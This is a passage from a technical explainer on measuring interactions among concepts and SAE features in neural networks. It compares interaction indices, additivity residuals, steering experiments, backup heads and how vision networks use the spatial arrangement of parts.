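| Banzhaf (pair) | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 (single; pair) | 0; 1/3 | 1; −2/3 | 1/3; 0 | 0; 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 (single; pair) | −1/6; 1/2 | 5/6; −1/2 | 1/3; 0 | 1/3; 0 |
| Harsanyi (single; pair; triple) | 0; 0; 1 | 1; −1; 1 | 1/3; 0; 0 | 0; 1; −2 |

With three concepts, the Shapley, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap pair scores are the same because all three indices weight the two contexts equally, but the scores can differ widely with 25 concepts. The next table shows how heavily a pair's score weights the two extreme contexts.

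| Index | None of the other 23 concepts present | All of the other 23 present |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 100% | 0% |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| Shapley interaction | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Banzhaf | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |

### The same network under different indices

The choice of index can change which network seems to have the stronger interactions. Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to small contexts, where the parts of an OR are already redundant but the parts of an AND do nothing yet, so its scores for OR pairs are twice as large in absolute value as those for AND pairs. Shapley, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap give the two functions pair scores of equal size and opposite sign. Someone who looked only at the Harsanyi pair scores would conclude that AND has no interaction, because Harsanyi assigns its whole effect to the triple.

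Different functions can also get identical scores. AND and MAJORITY have the same Shapley-Taylor scores at order 2, although two parts are enough for MAJORITY and not for AND. When three parts are interchangeable, the output with two parts has no effect on these scores, because the output with one part fixes the single scores and efficiency then fixes the pair scores. Faith-Shap gives AND and MAJORITY different scores, but it gives MAJORITY the same scores as SUM.

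Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize the Shapley interaction index for giving pairs in MAJORITY a score of zero, since one would expect nonzero pair scores in a function where any two parts are enough. Tsai and colleagues criticize Shapley-Taylor with an example in which eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person present adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair present subtracts 0.1 for possible friction. Tsai and colleagues therefore expect a pair score of about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091 and Banzhaf −0.113, but the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1.

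The differences for each context explain this. For two people working with no one else, Δ is 1.9, because neither could have started without the other. With one other person present it is −1.1, and with two or more it is −0.1. All four scores are correct averages of these numbers, but they use different weights. Anyone who expects −0.1 is giving large groups more weight than the case where the two have only each other to get started.

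All five indices agree on every pair's score when v has no terms for three or more concepts, because Δ is then the same in every context. They also distinguish the two four-part networks that have identical Sobol indices. In the network that counts complete wheel–window and bumper–headlight pairs, every index gives those two pairs a score of 1 and the other four pairs a score of 0.

Otherwise, the choice depends on the question:

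- To predict what happens when two concepts disappear from a real image, compute Δ with all the other concepts present. Averaged indices do not answer this.
- To write down the exact rule for a few concepts, use Harsanyi dividends. Five concepts have at most 31.
- To find out whether two concepts tend to help or replace each other across many contexts, use the Shapley interaction index or the Banzhaf index. Banzhaf is the natural partner for Sobol indices from fair-coin masks.
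- To divide the output among single concepts and pairs, use Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap is better if people will use the scores to predict outputs for other coalitions.

Published examples on real models mostly concern input features. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a version of the language model BERT that judges film reviews. In a review whose writer "never forgot" the film, "never" and "forgot" had negative individual scores, but the pair scored +0.818. In another, "only" and "good" had positive individual scores, but the pair scored −0.375. Dhamdhere and colleagues found mostly redundant pairs in a model of house prices, and they suspect correlated input columns are the cause. The formulas depend only on v(S), so they also apply to discovered concepts, though the size and sign of the interactions may well be different.

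### Interactions that average away

MAJORITY shows how a real interaction can get a score of zero. Wheel and window are complementary when the bumper is absent and redundant when it is present, so the two effects cancel when both contexts are weighted equally. A zero from an averaged index can therefore mean either that the concepts do not interact or that they interact in opposite ways in different contexts.

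One remedy is to average over each context size separately. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses multi-order interactions, where I⁽ᵐ⁾ is the average of Δ over contexts with exactly m other variables. The Shapley interaction index is the plain average of I⁽⁰⁾ through I⁽ⁿ⁻²⁾. For three parts, the multi-order interactions are the two rows of the first table in this section, and they distinguish all four functions.

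Deng and colleagues computed the average strength of these interactions for image classifiers, language models, models of 3D shapes and models of tabular data. Strength was typically high when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the other variables were present, and much lower around 50%. The pattern appeared early in training and stayed. The variables were inputs such as image patches, so it is not known whether concepts in a middle layer follow the same pattern.

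Deng and colleagues attribute the dip to learning difficulty. Middle-sized contexts are far more numerous and varied, so the training signals for interactions in them partly cancel. Their theoretical curve fits the measurements well, although they had to replace the number of inputs with a much smaller effective number.

A simpler possible explanation for low values at middle context sizes is that positive and negative interactions cancel. The measure averages Δ over all contexts of size m to get I⁽ᵐ⁾, and only then takes the absolute value. Among 25 concepts, a pair has one context of size 0 and one of size 23, but 1,352,078 of size 11. If Δ is positive in some of these and negative in others, the average can be small even when every difference is large. A low value could therefore mean that interactions are weak or that they are inconsistent. Reporting the average of |Δ| alongside the average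 of Δ would distinguish these cases.

Averaging over images can cause the same problem. If a pair is complementary in half the photographs and redundant in the rest, the class average may be close to zero. It is better to compute the index for each image and then look at the spread.

### Are pair scores enough?

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that a signed score for each pair of features cannot separate what a feature contributes in every context (uniqueness), what other features could contribute in its place (redundancy) and what it contributes only together with others (synergy).

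Their main example is a three-input version of PARITY, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To remove an input, they replace it with a random 0 or 1. If even one input is random, the output is 1 half the time, so v(S) is 1/2 unless S contains all three inputs. With all three, v is the real output y, which is 0 or 1. In other words,

v = 1/2 + (y − 1/2) × abc.

Under this removal rule, three-input PARITY is a rescaled AND. According to a theorem by Aghilar and colleagues, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair a score of 0, while the Shapley interaction index gives 1/4 or −1/4, depending on y. They conclude that the first two indices erase the interaction and that the third distorts it.

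The published formulas for the two indices give a different result. At order 2, we only need to multiply the scores for AND by y − 1/2. The table uses y = 1, and all the signs reverse for y = 0.

| Index | Each single input | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/6 | not scored |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | not scored |
| Either index, order 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

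The pair scores are zero only at order 3, where the triple's score contains the whole effect. The interaction would be missing from the results only if one computed an order-3 explanation and then discarded the triple's score.

A weaker version of the objection does hold. Suppose three concepts are interchangeable and the output is 0 when none is present. The outputs with one, two and three concepts can be any three numbers. An order-2 explanation, which scores only single concepts and pairs, has just two distinct scores here, so some different functions must get the same scores. For 25 concepts, an order-2 explanation has 325 scores, while there are more than 33 million possible dividends, one for each subset of concepts. Pair scores can be a good summary, but they cannot in general show whether an effect belongs to pairs or to larger groups.

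Aghilar and colleagues report extremes instead of averages, so positive and negative values of Δ don't cancel. A pair's synergy is the largest positive Δ in any context, and its redundancy is the size of the largest negative one. On the car functions, synergy and redundancy are 1 and 0 for AND, 0 and 1 for OR, 0 and 0 for SUM, and 1 and 1 for MAJORITY.

They also give each feature its own profile, based on how much the feature reduces the model's error. Uniqueness is the feature's smallest contribution in any context, redundancy is its contribution alone minus that minimum, and synergy is its largest contribution minus its contribution alone. This profile also fails to distinguish some interactions. For example, if the correct answer is 1, each feature has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1 under both AND and MAJORITY.

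Squared error can also make parts look redundant when the network only adds them up. Under SUM, the squared errors with zero, one, two and three parts are 1, 4/9, 1/9 and 0. The first part reduces the error by 5/9 and the last by only 1/9, so each part gets a redundancy of 4/9. Probabilities cause the same problem, because a curved output scale can create interactions. Computing Δ on a logit avoids it.

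Extremes also depend on a single context, which may never occur in practice. When outputs are sampled or noisy, the largest of millions of measured differences will tend to overestimate the true difference. So it makes sense to report the context along with the extreme and, where outputs are random, to measure the difference in that context again with fresh samples.

In the most relevant experiment, Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 coalitions of ten GPT-2 attention heads on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. Among the three pairs of heads that copy the name into the answer, average synergy was 0.272 and average redundancy was 0.165. At least some of these pairs were therefore complementary in one context, and at least some were redundant. For other kinds of heads, one of the two values was close to zero. Attention heads are fixed components of the network,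 not discovered concepts, but the result suggests that averaging over contexts can hide joint effects in real models as well as in toy functions.

### Computing the scores for 25 concepts

CRAFT usually extracts 25 concepts per class, which form 300 pairs, 2,300 triples and 33,554,432 coalitions (subsets of any size). The exact score for even one pair can depend on the network's output for every coalition. At 10,000 runs of the upper network per second, computing all these outputs would take almost an hour per image.

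*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) computed exact Faith-Shap scores for 20 input features, with about a million coalitions, in under 10 seconds, but its method first needs the output for each coalition. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) shows that exact Shapley-Taylor scores can be computed efficiently if v has a suitable chain-like structure. It also shows that the problem is #P-hard without such structure, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist.

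With more than about 20 concepts, sampling is usually necessary. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced a method called ProxySHAP, which learns a cheap imitation of v and computes the scores from that. For concepts, it would work as follows:

1. Draw a few thousand coalitions, choosing each size with equal probability.
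2. Run the upper network on each coalition and record the output.
3. Train an ensemble of decision trees to predict the output from a list of 0s and 1s that says which concepts are present.
4. Compute the trees' interaction scores exactly. Each leaf of a tree applies to coalitions that contain certain concepts and lack certain others, and a formula gives the scores for such a rule. Adding up the leaves gives the scores for the whole ensemble.
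5. If there are few enough concepts, estimate the interactions in the trees' errors from the same sample, and add them to the scores.

For AND, a perfect tree has one leaf with a value of 1, and reaching that leaf requires all three parts. That leaf contributes 1/2 to the Shapley interaction index of each pair, and the other leaves contribute nothing. Step 4 works for all five indices, so one set of network runs is enough to compare them.

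Step 5 corrects for trees that have learned v badly. The corrected scores are exact if the sample includes every coalition. But the correction adds noise, and the bound on its variance grows as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of sampled coalitions, where k is the size of the interaction. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 players, or for samples much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. Pairs among 25 concepts are within this range. For triples, nᵏ⁻¹ is 625, and the correction worsened some of Thies and colleagues' estimates for larger interactions.

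Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, with input features, image patches, words and graph nodes as the players. They measured the squared error relative to the squared size of the true scores. ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both small and large samples, often by several orders of magnitude. In many of the tabular tests, the model was itself an ensemble of trees, which probably favours imitating it with trees, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks.

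None of these tests used discovered concepts, so the error should be checked for each new application, for example by holding back some coalitions and measuring how well the trees predict their outputs. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses accuracy on held-back coalitions as a guide to the accuracy of the scores. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) shows, for surrogates of this general kind, that if no prediction for any coalition is off by more than ε, no pair's Shapley interaction index is off by more than 4ε. A held-back sample cannot guarantee such an ε, because it doesn't include every coalition. Trees may also have trouble with functions such as PARITY, where neither concept helps until the other is known, because the fitting algorithm chooses each split for its immediate benefit.

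When few model evaluations are possible, one can measure interactions among only the most important concepts. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this for text, selecting words by their individual scores. For concepts, the total-order Sobol index is a safer filter than the Shapley value, because the two concepts in PARITY have Shapley values of 0 but total-order indices of 1. With the ten highest-scoring concepts, it is feasible to evaluate all 1,024 coalitions. The results then describe interactions with the other 15 concepts held fixed, so one should say whether those were present or absent.

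Computing Δ for every pair in only the empty and full contexts takes even fewer runs. With 25 concepts, each context needs 326 runs, made up of one for the starting point, 25 for single concepts and 300 for pairs. The 652 runs give exact differences for both contexts, and the two values for each pair distinguish AND, OR, SUM and MAJORITY. They can still miss interactions that occur only in contexts of intermediate size. For example, if the output is 1 whenever at least three of five concepts are present, every pair has a difference of 0 in the empty and full contexts, but 1 when one other concept is present and −1 when two are. It is therefore sensible to also test a few hundred random contexts of intermediate size.

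## Measuring how much an additive explanation leaves out

Scoring pairs of concepts takes much more work than scoring single concepts, so it helps to check first whether interactions matter for the network and output in question. The most direct test is to fit the best additive explanation and measure its prediction error on coalitions left out of the fit. If the error is large, no set of single-concept scores can reproduce the response function, whichever method produced them.

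### The procedure

For one input, with a fixed layer, output and removal rule, the test goes as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin for each concept to decide whether to keep it. Repeat until there are several hundred coalitions.
2. Run the upper network on each coalition and record the output v(S).
3. Set about a third of the coalitions aside.
4. Fit a constant plus one number per concept to the rest by least squares.
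5. Predict the outputs of the coalitions set aside, and divide the mean squared error by the variance of those outputs.
6. Add a term for every pair of concepts, fit again on the same coalitions, and repeat step 5.

Step 5 estimates what Ma and colleagues call the SAE additivity residual:

residual = smallest possible average of (v(S) − c − sum of wᵢ over the concepts in S)² / Var(v(S)).

The minimum is over the constant c and the weights wᵢ. The residual is 0 if an additive explanation is exact and 1 if it predicts no better than a constant. If there are few enough concepts to run every coalition, the residual can be computed exactly and step 3 is unnecessary.

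In the table, a, b and c are 1 when a part is present and 0 when it is absent. MAJORITY gives 1 when at least two of the three parts are present.

| Response function | Best additive explanation | Residual | Residual after adding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | (a + b + c)/3 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | −1/4 + (a + b + c)/4 | 4/7 | 1/7 |
| OR | 1/2 + (a + b + c)/4 | 4/7 | 1/7 |
| MAJORITY | −1/4 + (a + b + c)/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
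| PARITY (two concepts) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

For AND, the best additive explanation predicts −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2 when zero, one, two and three parts are present, while the true outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean squared error is 1/16 and the variance of the output is 7/64, so the explanation leaves out 4/7 of the variance. AND and OR have the same weights and differ only in the constant, so a bar chart of the weights would look the same for both.

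Pair terms can miss a real interaction. In MAJORITY, the pair interactions average to zero across contexts, so the whole residual comes from the three-way interaction. If step 6 brings no improvement, the remaining error may still come from interactions among three or more concepts.

### Interaction variance and ranking errors

Ma and colleagues prove that when the masks are independent, the residual equals the share of variance due to interactions, which is 1 minus the sum of the first-order Sobol indices. If each mask is a fair coin flip, each pair contributes its squared Banzhaf index divided by 16 times the variance. The three pairs in AND each have an index of 1/2, so together they contribute 3/64 to a total variance of 7/64, which accounts for the drop from 4/7 to 1/7 in the table. Like the Sobol indices, the residual does not distinguish complementary concepts from redundant ones.

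A second theorem concerns rankings, since users often only want to know which of two coalitions gives the higher output. Suppose we draw pairs of coalitions at random. Whenever an additive explanation reverses or ties a pair, we count the squared difference between their true outputs. The ordering error is the sum of these counts divided by the sum of the squared differences over all pairs drawn. For the best additive explanation, this error cannot exceed the residual, because an explanation that reverses or ties two outputs gets their difference wrong by at least the size of that difference.

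An additive explanation can order coalitions correctly and still leave a residual. For AND, it gives the full coalition the highest prediction, so it never reverses two coalitions with different outputs, and its ordering error is 0 even though the residual is 4/7. The same can happen with a sigmoid. For the probability computed from the logit −4 + 2a + 2b + 2c, the additive explanation ranks all eight coalitions perfectly but leaves a residual of about 0.06. Good rankings are therefore weak evidence that a network uses its concepts separately.

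### Sparse autoencoder features in language models

Ma and colleagues applied the test to three language models: Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token position and ran 384 coalitions, fitting on 256 and testing on the other 128. They studied six behaviours in each model, giving 18 combinations, and used logits or differences between logits as the outputs. The table gives the median residual over 1,000 prompts.

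| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Comparing numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

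An additive explanation typically captures more than 90% of the variance. It also ranks unseen coalitions well. Rank fidelity, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged 0.9782 for the additive model and 0.9959 with pair terms, improving in all 18 settings. The coalition that the additive model predicted would have the highest output fell short of the actual best by 2.7% of the output range on average, compared with 0.5% for the pair model.

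The pair model has 137 coefficients and the additive model only 17, so some of the improvement might come simply from having more coefficients. As a control, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms, and the pair model ranked coalitions better in all 18 settings. This shows that the pairs matter, but it doesn't fairly compare pairs with triples, because each control model included only about a fifth of the 560 triples that 16 features can form.

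#### How many coalitions to run

Estimates of the residual are noisier than estimates of rank fidelity. When Ma and colleagues drew fresh coalitions for the same prompts, the residual typically varied by about 14% and rank fidelity by less than half a percent.

The estimate is also too high on average, because least squares adds an error of its own. With p coefficients and n fitting coalitions, a standard approximation multiplies the true residual by

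1 + p / (n − p − 1).

For 256 coalitions, the factor is 1.07 for the additive model and 2.16 for the pair model. In measurements by Ma and colleagues, the average residual after pair terms fell from 0.0307 with 160 fitting coalitions to 0.0092 with 256. This is a 3.36-fold drop, close to the 3.34 that the formula gives. The true residual after pair terms is therefore probably nearer 0.004, which would mean that pairs explain more of the interaction than the published figures show.

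Keeping the inflation below 10% requires about 11 fitting coalitions per coefficient. For 25 concepts, that means about 290 coalitions for the additive model and 3,600 for the pair model.

### Rotated features and earlier layers

A low residual might have little to do with the SAE. Perhaps the rest of the network responds almost linearly to any change of this size, in which case arbitrary directions would look just as additive. To check this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same subspace and add up to the same total. With three parts, one such set has the form

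−1/3 wheel + 2/3 window + 2/3 bumper,

and the other two mixtures give the −1/3 to the window and to the bumper.

The SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated ones in all 18 settings, but the gap varied widely. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the medians were 0.022 and 0.120. For number comparison in the same model, they were 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the SAE features had a lower residual than the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts.

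The average squared size of the change to the activation is the same for both sets, so larger perturbations cannot explain the gap. Removing the mixture above takes away two thirds of the window and two thirds of the bumper, but raises the wheel to four thirds of its original strength. Removing an SAE feature never raises another feature above its normal level. Rotated features may therefore look less additive partly because the direction of the change leaves more unusual activations. The result still supports using SAE features for this kind of experiment, but it doesn't prove that the network computes with them.

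All 18 settings use layers roughly two thirds to three quarters of the way through the network. At the earliest layers tested, the residuals were much higher, ranging from 0.11 to 0.28 for copying, factual recall and name completion. The residual fell between the earliest and latest layers in eight of nine comparisons. For copying in Mistral-7B, for example, it fell from 0.177 to 0.020. The exception was copying in Llama-3.1 8B, where it rose from 0.200 to 0.256. Pairs of features accounted for a larger share of the residual at the later layer in all nine, which suggests that interactions at early layers more often involve three or more features.

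The residuals for rotated features also fell in eight of nine comparisons, so at least part of the trend comes from the shorter computation remaining after a late layer, regardless of the coordinates used. Late-layer features may also represent combinations that the network has already formed. For both reasons, the low residuals in the table are weak evidence about how the network combined simpler features in earlier layers.

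### Steering directions are much less additive

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations. In each layer, *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) finds the SAE feature whose activation correlates most strongly with correct answers, then adds that feature's direction at the same strength for every prompt. The strength is the feature's average activation on correctly answered examples.

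Ma and colleagues took 16 of these directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each from a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. The output was the model's accuracy.

| Model of the combined effect | Residual | Rank fidelity | Ordering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.642 | 0.587 | 0.144 |
| With pair terms | 0.389 | 0.779 | 0.061 |

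Someone who tested the 16 directions separately and added up their effects would often choose the wrong combination. Pair terms help considerably on the whole exam, but not in every subject. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. The pair model had a higher residual than the additive model in five of the 14 subjects. Fitting error could account for these increases. With 512 fitting coalitions, pair terms that explained nothing would raise the residual by about a third, and the largest increase, in law, was 21%.

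Several differences between the two experiments could explain why steering is so much less additive than removal:

- **Accuracy has a threshold.** A question counts as right only if the correct option has the highest logit, so directions whose effects add up in the logits can still seem to interact in the accuracy. Averaging over questions cancels some of this, but probably not all.
- **The directions act in series.** A direction added at layer 12 changes the activations to which the model later adds the directions for layers 14 to 30. In the removal experiment, all 16 features are in the same layer.
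- **Steering can add features that do not belong.** Removal weakens features that are already active on the prompt. Steering adds the same amount to every prompt, including those where the feature is normally absent or already strong.
- **Many of the single effects are weak.** One version of CorrSteer keeps only the directions that improve accuracy on validation questions. For MMLU-Pro on this model, Cho and colleagues kept 5 of 31, so at least 11 of the 16 directions had failed this test. The residual is a share of the variance, and it can be high when the single effects are close to zero even if the interactions are also small.

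The residual also depends on the number of directions. In a smaller run, it rose from 0.26 for six directions to 0.78 for 16. For copying in Gemma-3 1B, it rose only from 0.021 for six features to 0.030 for 16.

Repeating the steering experiment with the average logit margin of the correct answer would show how much of the 0.642 comes from the threshold. Reporting the variance of the accuracy would show whether the interactions are large enough to matter in practice.

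The effects of two steering vectors can add up exactly even when their directions overlap, so overlap alone does not show that they interact. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the vectors for a concise and an expert tone point in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.45), while those for a casual and an empathetic tone partly coincide (0.46), so a sum of them can cancel or overshoot.

### What the most active features leave untested

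Choosing the 16 most active features makes the experiment manageable, but a feature's activity is a poor guide to its influence. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected features for tasks that language models learn from examples in the prompt. Removing these features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by more than one would expect from removing equally active random features. The 16 may therefore leave out some of the features that matter most for a behaviour.

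The features outside the 16 also stay in place throughout. If one of them can substitute for a feature under test, removing the tested feature has little effect, and the residual doesn't reveal the substitute.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, which has three attention heads that copy the right name into a sentence. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for that name, measured as a logit difference, by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. A test that varied only the three main heads would therefore make them look nearly irrelevant. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group separately.

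*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also reports redundancy in GPT-2's handling of names, but its evidence is weaker. The model still answered 98% of prompts correctly after 15 name features were removed together, and the paper concludes from this that there are redundant pathways. However, each feature responds to one preferred name and hardly affects prompts with other names. Removing one feature lowers the logit difference on prompts with its preferred name by 0.67 on average, from a typical value of 3.71, so most answers would stay correct even without redundant pathways.

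To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking picked out the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best ranking based on the intact model alone scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score was only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the model is disturbed.

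The same check should work for concepts. After testing a set, researchers can remove the whole set and remeasure the effect of each remaining concept. The next test should include any concept whose effect has grown sharply.

### Joint removals in a model of single cells

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied joint removal in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. The experiment used eight triplets of SAE features. Seven combined features for the same biological process, such as cell division, and one combined features for two processes. For each triplet, Kendiukhov removed every possible combination of its features in 200 cells and recorded the effect on features in layer 17.

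The effect of removing two features together averaged about 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and the effect of removing three averaged 0.59 times the sum. Of 5,000 measured effects of removing three features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum, 290 were about equal to it and 7 were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that the features are heavily redundant and that the model contains no higher-order gates that require several of them at once.

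The second conclusion does not follow, because removal effects are subadditive for an AND and superadditive for an OR, as with the car parts. This is how the ratios compare:

| | Ratio for pairs | Ratio for triples |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| SUM | 1 | 1 |
| OR | no finite value, since the separate effects are 0 | no finite value |
| Geneformer | 0.74 | 0.59 |

If anything, Geneformer deviates from SUM toward AND. Kendiukhov also found that removing a third feature after the other two had little further effect and interpreted this as redundancy, but this again fits an AND. In an OR, only the third removal would have an effect.

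The effect measure could produce these ratios even without any interaction. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a companion paper on the same model, defines the effect size, Cohen's d, as the average change in a feature divided by its standard deviation. The methods of both papers suggest that this standard deviation is taken across cells. Suppose two removals have equal effects that add up and vary independently across cells. Removing both doubles the average change but increases its standard deviation by a factor of √2, so d also grows by only √2. The ratio is then √2/2, or 0.71, for pairs and √3/3, or 0.58, for triples, close to the observed 0.74 and 0.59.

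A third possibility is that the features in a triplet, which come from layers 0, 5 and 11, form a chain. If the layer 0 feature drives the layer 5 feature, which in turn drives the layer 11 feature, then removing any one of them breaks the chain, just as removing any input to an AND turns it off. The companion paper reports such sequences, including one that leads from DNA damage in layer 0 through layer 5 to cell division in layer 17.

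The results are evidence against strong OR-like redundancy within these triplets, since redundancy should often make the joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects. They don't show whether the features form ANDs, form chains or just add up. The existing data could narrow this down, because the seven removals and the intact run cover all eight coalitions. Using average changes instead of d, one could compute what each feature adds when the other two are absent. This equals the drop from removing the feature alone if the effects add up, and is close to zero if the features form an AND or a chain. One could then distinguish an AND from a chain by checking whether removing the earlier feature also switches off the later ones.

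### Interactions inside the decoder

In all of these experiments, the decoder adds the features up and any interaction arises further on in the network. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, build interactions into the decoder itself. Their example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can represent the word with a dedicated feature, which hides its parts, or as "star" plus "coffee", which does not distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention both. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds terms for pairs and triples of features:

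a ≈ constant + sum of uᵢdᵢ + sum of uᵢuⱼdᵢⱼ + sum of uᵢuⱼuₖdᵢⱼₖ.

A pair's direction dᵢⱼ contributes to the activation only when both features are active. With 16,384 features, there are more than 134 million pairs, far too many to learn an independent direction for each. PolySAE therefore projects the features into a small shared space, typically with 64 dimensions, and computes all the pair and triple terms there. For GPT-2 small, this increases the number of parameters by about 3%.

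Across four language models, the reconstruction error was about the same as for ordinary SAEs. Single features predicted properties of a text, such as its topic or language, about 8 percentage points better on average. The strength of a pair term was almost uncorrelated with how often the two features occur together (0.06), so the terms do not just record common word pairs. Koromilas and colleagues had a language model rate how well 70,000 pairs matched the concept one would expect from the two features, and 12% scored above 0.9.

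The PolySAE paper also reports that the learned directions can steer GPT-2. Adding the directions for "canada" and "oil" made the model complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". But this experiment added only the two single directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, without the pair direction dᵢⱼ. It shows that PolySAE learns useful single features, but it doesn't test how the pair terms affect the output.

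Interactions can occur in reconstructing the activation without occurring in the output, and vice versa. The toy ReLU networks for AND and OR have a purely additive decoder, but the parts still interact in the output. Conversely, a strong pair term in the decoder has no effect on the output if the output is insensitive to the direction dᵢⱼ.

The choice of decoder can also change the residual, even when the network stays the same. Suppose the upper network is a single linear step that responds only to a direction for "wheel with window". PolySAE can represent this direction as the pair term of "wheel" and "window". Setting either coefficient to zero also removes the pair term, so v is an AND of two concepts and the residual is 1/3. An ordinary SAE might instead have a separate feature for "wheel with window", whose effect adds to those of the other features, so the residual is 0. The residual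 therefore depends on both the network and the dictionary, and a dictionary with many compound features can make a network look more additive than a dictionary that keeps the parts separate would.

Reconstruction error cannot replace the residual as a measure of how much an additive explanation leaves out. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B and counted how often the additive model was wrong about whether removing a set of features would raise or lower the output. Across three behaviours, these mistakes correlated with the residual (0.27 to 0.43) but hardly at all with reconstruction error (−0.11 to −0.01). Some of the correlation with the residual is expected, because the mistakes and the residual are calculated from the same predictions. The near-zero correlation with reconstruction error is more informative, because it means an SAE can reproduce activations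 accurately and still have features whose individual effects do not sum to their joint effect.

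## Testing whether a vision network uses separate parts or their arrangement

A test of whether a network uses the arrangement of parts has to change the image itself, for example by moving a car's wheels to its roof. Removing concepts can't show whether the network would still recognize that car, and many concept methods discard the positions of the parts before they compute any score.

### How averaging over positions loses the arrangement

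An image network computes activations at each position in a grid, so each concept could have a separate coefficient at each position. In convolutional networks, CRAFT averages the activations over all positions before it extracts concepts. PatchSAE, the method in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024), computes SAE features for each patch, then averages them to describe a whole image or class.

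A grid with four positions shows what gets lost.

| Position | Intact car | Scrambled car |
|---|---|---|
| top left | window | wheel |
| top right | window | window |
| bottom left | wheel | window |
| bottom right | wheel | wheel |
| average wheel coefficient | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| average window coefficient | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the upper network receives only these averages, v(S) is the same for both pictures, and so is every Shapley value, Sobol index and interaction index calculated from it.

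In a real network, moving the parts may change the coefficients, because the activation at one position also depends on its surroundings. For example, the "wheel" coefficient might fall when there is no window above the wheel. The averages would then differ, but only because a lower layer had already used the arrangement.

Some methods keep the positions of concepts. Fel and colleagues criticize ICE for treating grass at the bottom of an image as a different concept from grass at the top. That criticism is fair for grass, but a wheel's position may matter. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) notes that teapots and vases can share concepts such as a handle, a spout and flowers, so that only the spatial relations between these concepts explain the classification. *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (2021) connects the concepts found in an image into a graph, where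 each link holds the locations of two concepts and a learned strength of dependency. A second network learns these strengths, so a strong link still needs checking on the original network.

### Networks that ignore arrangement by design

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that cannot use the overall arrangement of parts in an image. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, so that each top-level feature depends on a small square of the image. A linear classifier computes the evidence for each class from each square, and the class's logit is the average of that evidence over all squares. An image of five loose wheels would therefore give more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

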